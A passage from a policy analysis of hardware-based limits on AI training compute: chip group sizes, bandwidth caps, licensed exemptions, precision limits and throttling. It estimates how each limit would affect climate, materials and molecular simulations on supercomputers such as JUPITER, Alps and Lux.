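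Sixteen groups of 128 chips could share the 1.25 km simulation only if they exchanged the edges of their regions quickly enough. Each region would have about 18,000 border cells. The atmosphere has 90 levels and 12.5 variables per cell, so each exchange would be 165 MB per group at eight bytes per number. Each step takes 0.3 seconds on 2,048 chips, so a group would have to send about 540 MB/s. This is probably an underestimate, because it assumes one exchange per step and ignores the ocean, where the model needs communication across the whole machine.

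One simulated day would take more than four months at 1 Mb/s and 12 days at 11 Mb/s, the rate a GB300 rack needs for uncompressed text. The American proposal's 1 GB/s might be just enough.

A bandwidth limit therefore hurts this simulation more than it hurts AI training. Training groups can work separately for 30 steps or more, because averaging their results later still produces a good model. In the simulation, a storm that crosses from one region into the next has to appear there at the next step. Sending the edge data for several steps together would reduce the number of messages but not the amount of data. The simulation's 540 MB/s is about 40 times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication version of the Llama run would need, and about ten times the figure for Kimi K3. No single bandwidth limit could allow the climate run and block low-communication training.

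Even ordinary datacentre networks slow some of these programs. *CosmoLattice 2.0* (2026) describes a program for lattice field theory, which simulates physical fields on a grid. With 768 points per side, the program was visibly less efficient on eight A100s across two servers than on the four in one server.

### Programs in which every chip exchanges with every other

*Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) tests a program that predicts how small particles form and grow inside an alloy. Nearly all of its communication between servers happens during Fourier transforms. On the American supercomputer Frontier, a simulation on a grid with 576 points per side kept more than 70% of its efficiency when scaled from 8 GPUs to 32. Larger grids scaled to many more GPUs, but the time to solution rose abruptly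 at 2,048 GPUs in one case and at 8,192 in another.

With the same number of grid points per GPU as the smallest test, a group of 72 could hold a grid with about 1,200 points per side. Simulating twice the volume that 128 GPUs can hold would require two groups of that size to swap half their data in every transform. At eight bytes per point, each group would send 12 GB. Each swap would take 12 seconds at 1 GB/s or 27 hours at 1 Mb/s, and a simulation needs many transforms.

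Scientists can sometimes choose a method that communicates less. *Petascale turbulence simulation using a highly parallel fast multipole method on GPUs* (Yokota, 2011) compared two ways of simulating turbulence. The standard Fourier method achieved only 14% parallel efficiency because of its all-to-all exchanges. A particle-based method scaled well to more than 4,000 GPUs and gave matching results for the energy of the flow. But it still needed thousands of connected chips, so it would not help much under a limit of 1 Mb/s.

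Molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, may fit within one group more easily. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) tested GROMACS, a widely used program, on mixtures of 45,000 to 46 million atoms, including runs on a single 72-GPU rack. The tests left out the Fourier transforms that many such simulations use for long-range electrical forces, so they cover only the easier part of the problem.

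### Supercomputers above a group limit

The machines in the table use chips that are also used in AI clusters. Klocke and colleagues give the chip counts for JUPITER and Alps. The counts for the three European machines in development come from IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026), which reads like an Nvidia announcement. The last two columns show the factor by which each machine would exceed each limit.

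| Machine | Accelerators | Limit of 72 | Limit of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne National Laboratory's planned centre | 100,000 GPUs | 1,389 | 781 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200s | 327 | 184 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | 149 | 84 |
| IT4LIA, in development | Over 8,000 Blackwell GPUs | 111 | 63 |
| Lux, United States | Over 4,000 AMD MI355Xs | 56 | 31 |
| HammerHAI, Germany, in development | Over 850 Blackwell GPUs | 12 | 7 |
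| Mimer, Sweden, in development | 400 Blackwell GPUs | 6 | 3 |

The group limit might matter less to these machines than the cap on traffic between groups. JUPITER has four chips in each server and connects the servers over a network at 200 Gbit/s per chip. A rule that applied only to the fast links inside a server would not affect it. But 128 of its chips can send 3.2 TB/s over the network, 3,200 times the 1 GB/s cap in the American proposal. Without a cap on that traffic, the rules would not limit training compute.

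Rules that cover only accelerators would also miss some very powerful machines. LineShine in Shenzhen, which tops the ranking, uses only ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware reports that it sustains 2.198×10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 3.6 times as much in a mixed-precision test. At the higher speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 146 days, though training would probably run more slowly than the benchmark.

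### Training scientific AI models

Scientists also train AI models, and these runs resemble the ones that thresholds are meant to cover. *ORBIT-2* (2025) describes models with up to 10 billion parameters that add fine detail to coarse weather and climate data. The largest model trained at a sustained 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s on 32,768 GPUs. The published tests give speeds but not the total compute for a finished model, so it is unclear which thresholds a full training run would exceed.

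At that speed, a run would reach the treaty draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about an hour and a half, and its ceiling of 10^24 in 6.4 days. It would reach the European threshold in 64 days and the Californian one in 21 months. A biology model training at the same speed would have passed the revoked executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 in 15 hours.

A group of 128 of the same GPUs would take 256 days to do one day of this work. Newer chips would shorten that. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 128 H100s would need about 35 days.

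A scientific model is smaller than a large language model, so separate groups could share its training more easily. With the savings Scher and Thiergart assumed, an update for a model with 10 billion parameters would be 200 MB and take 27 minutes to send at 1 Mb/s, compared with 18 hours for Llama. An update for a model with 126 million parameters, the size of one of the smaller ORBIT-2 models, would take 20 seconds. Published tests of low-communication training have mostly used language models, so the method may work less well on weather data.

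### Exempting machines by licence

The simplest way to protect scientific computing is to license some machines to exceed the limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls export controls a blunt instrument that can harm legitimate users, and reports considerable disagreement over whether technical safeguards could separate legitimate uses from dangerous ones. Licensing avoids that technical problem by leaving the decision to people.

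A chip can't apply this exemption without outside information, because its workload doesn't show that it belongs to a weather service. An authority could raise an adjustable cap for a named machine, or the chipmaker could assign all of JUPITER's 23,536 chips to one fixed set, which would need no contact after the sale. Either way, someone would first have to decide whether the applicant qualifies.

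The exemption also removes the bound on that machine's training compute. If JUPITER's chips ran at the H100's 16-bit peak, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in five days and 10^26 in 50. Argonne's 100,000 GPUs would reach 10^26 in 12 days even if they were no faster than H100s. To keep either machine below a threshold, an authority would have to monitor its use.

Scientific machines account for a small share of AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the share held by governments and universities shrank between 2019 and 2025 as companies built their own systems. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, and JUPITER would be about 0.16% of that. But the thresholds are fixed amounts of compute, so even JUPITER's small share is enough to pass all of them.

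Exempt machines would also serve customers other than scientists. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), half of Lux's computing time is reserved for a federal science programme and the rest is for sale. Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) reports that Argonne wants private investors to pay for much of its centre, starting with at least $6 billion, and is asking companies how they might reserve capacity there. An authority would need to check each customer's work, or the exemption could become a way to rent an unrestricted cluster.

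### Limiting only low-precision arithmetic

Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. A chip could be allowed to use the full bandwidth of its outside links only while its low-precision arithmetic is switched off. It could apply this rule without outside information because every instruction specifies its number format. There seems to be no published design for such a rule.

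The rule would leave a gap because developers could still train with 64-bit numbers. Lux's peak speed is 2×10^19 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic but only 3.17×10^17 in 64-bit, about 63 times lower. Using only 64-bit arithmetic, Lux would need 37 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a year to reach 10^25 and ten years to reach 10^26. Because the rule doesn't limit the number of chips, a developer could use 100,000 of the same chips to reach 10^26 in about five months.

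The rule would also have to cover 32-bit arithmetic, which some simulations use and AI models can be trained with. Allowing it would widen the gap, but forbidding it would hurt those simulations.

The rule would still restrict much of the science planned for new machines. Lux's first projects include AI agents for designing fusion plants and a programme to build AI models for materials research, both of which need the low-precision arithmetic that the rule would limit.

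A lifetime allowance of low-precision operations for each chip could close part of the gap. If all of JUPITER's chips were joined in one fixed set and each were limited to 4.2×10^20 of these operations, the whole machine could never exceed 10^25. Its 64-bit simulations would continue as before, but each chip would use up its allowance in five days at peak speed, so the scientists could do very little AI work on the machine.

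A cap on arithmetic speed may hinder climate science less than a cap on links. Klocke and colleagues found that memory speed limits their climate model more than arithmetic speed does. A chip with fast memory and slow low-precision arithmetic, like the H20 that Nvidia designed for China, might run such a model well if its 64-bit arithmetic were fast enough. But a cap on arithmetic speed does not limit how many chips an owner can combine.

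### Throttling only AI work

The last option is to slow a chip only when it runs AI. Ma and Forzani simulated four controls that slow a chip's memory system, and tested them on a language model and six other programs, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. Three of the controls slowed the other programs far less than they slowed the language model. The fourth, which limits access to shared memory, also slowed a program that updates each grid point from its neighbours, much as weather models do. Disabling some of the chip's cores slowed almost every program.

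These results come from small sample programs on one simulated A100, so they don't show what would happen to a simulation spread over thousands of chips.

A throttle that acts only during AI work needs a way to recognise that work. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use, network traffic and memory traffic. A chip could measure some of these signals itself, but the tests took place in cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms, which would slow legitimate simulations. Any training that the classifier missed would continue at full speed.

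Makers could leave the memory controls on permanently, so that the chip would not need recognition or any outside information. Scientific computing would then slow down less than AI. But throttled chips could still reach any threshold with more time or in larger numbers.
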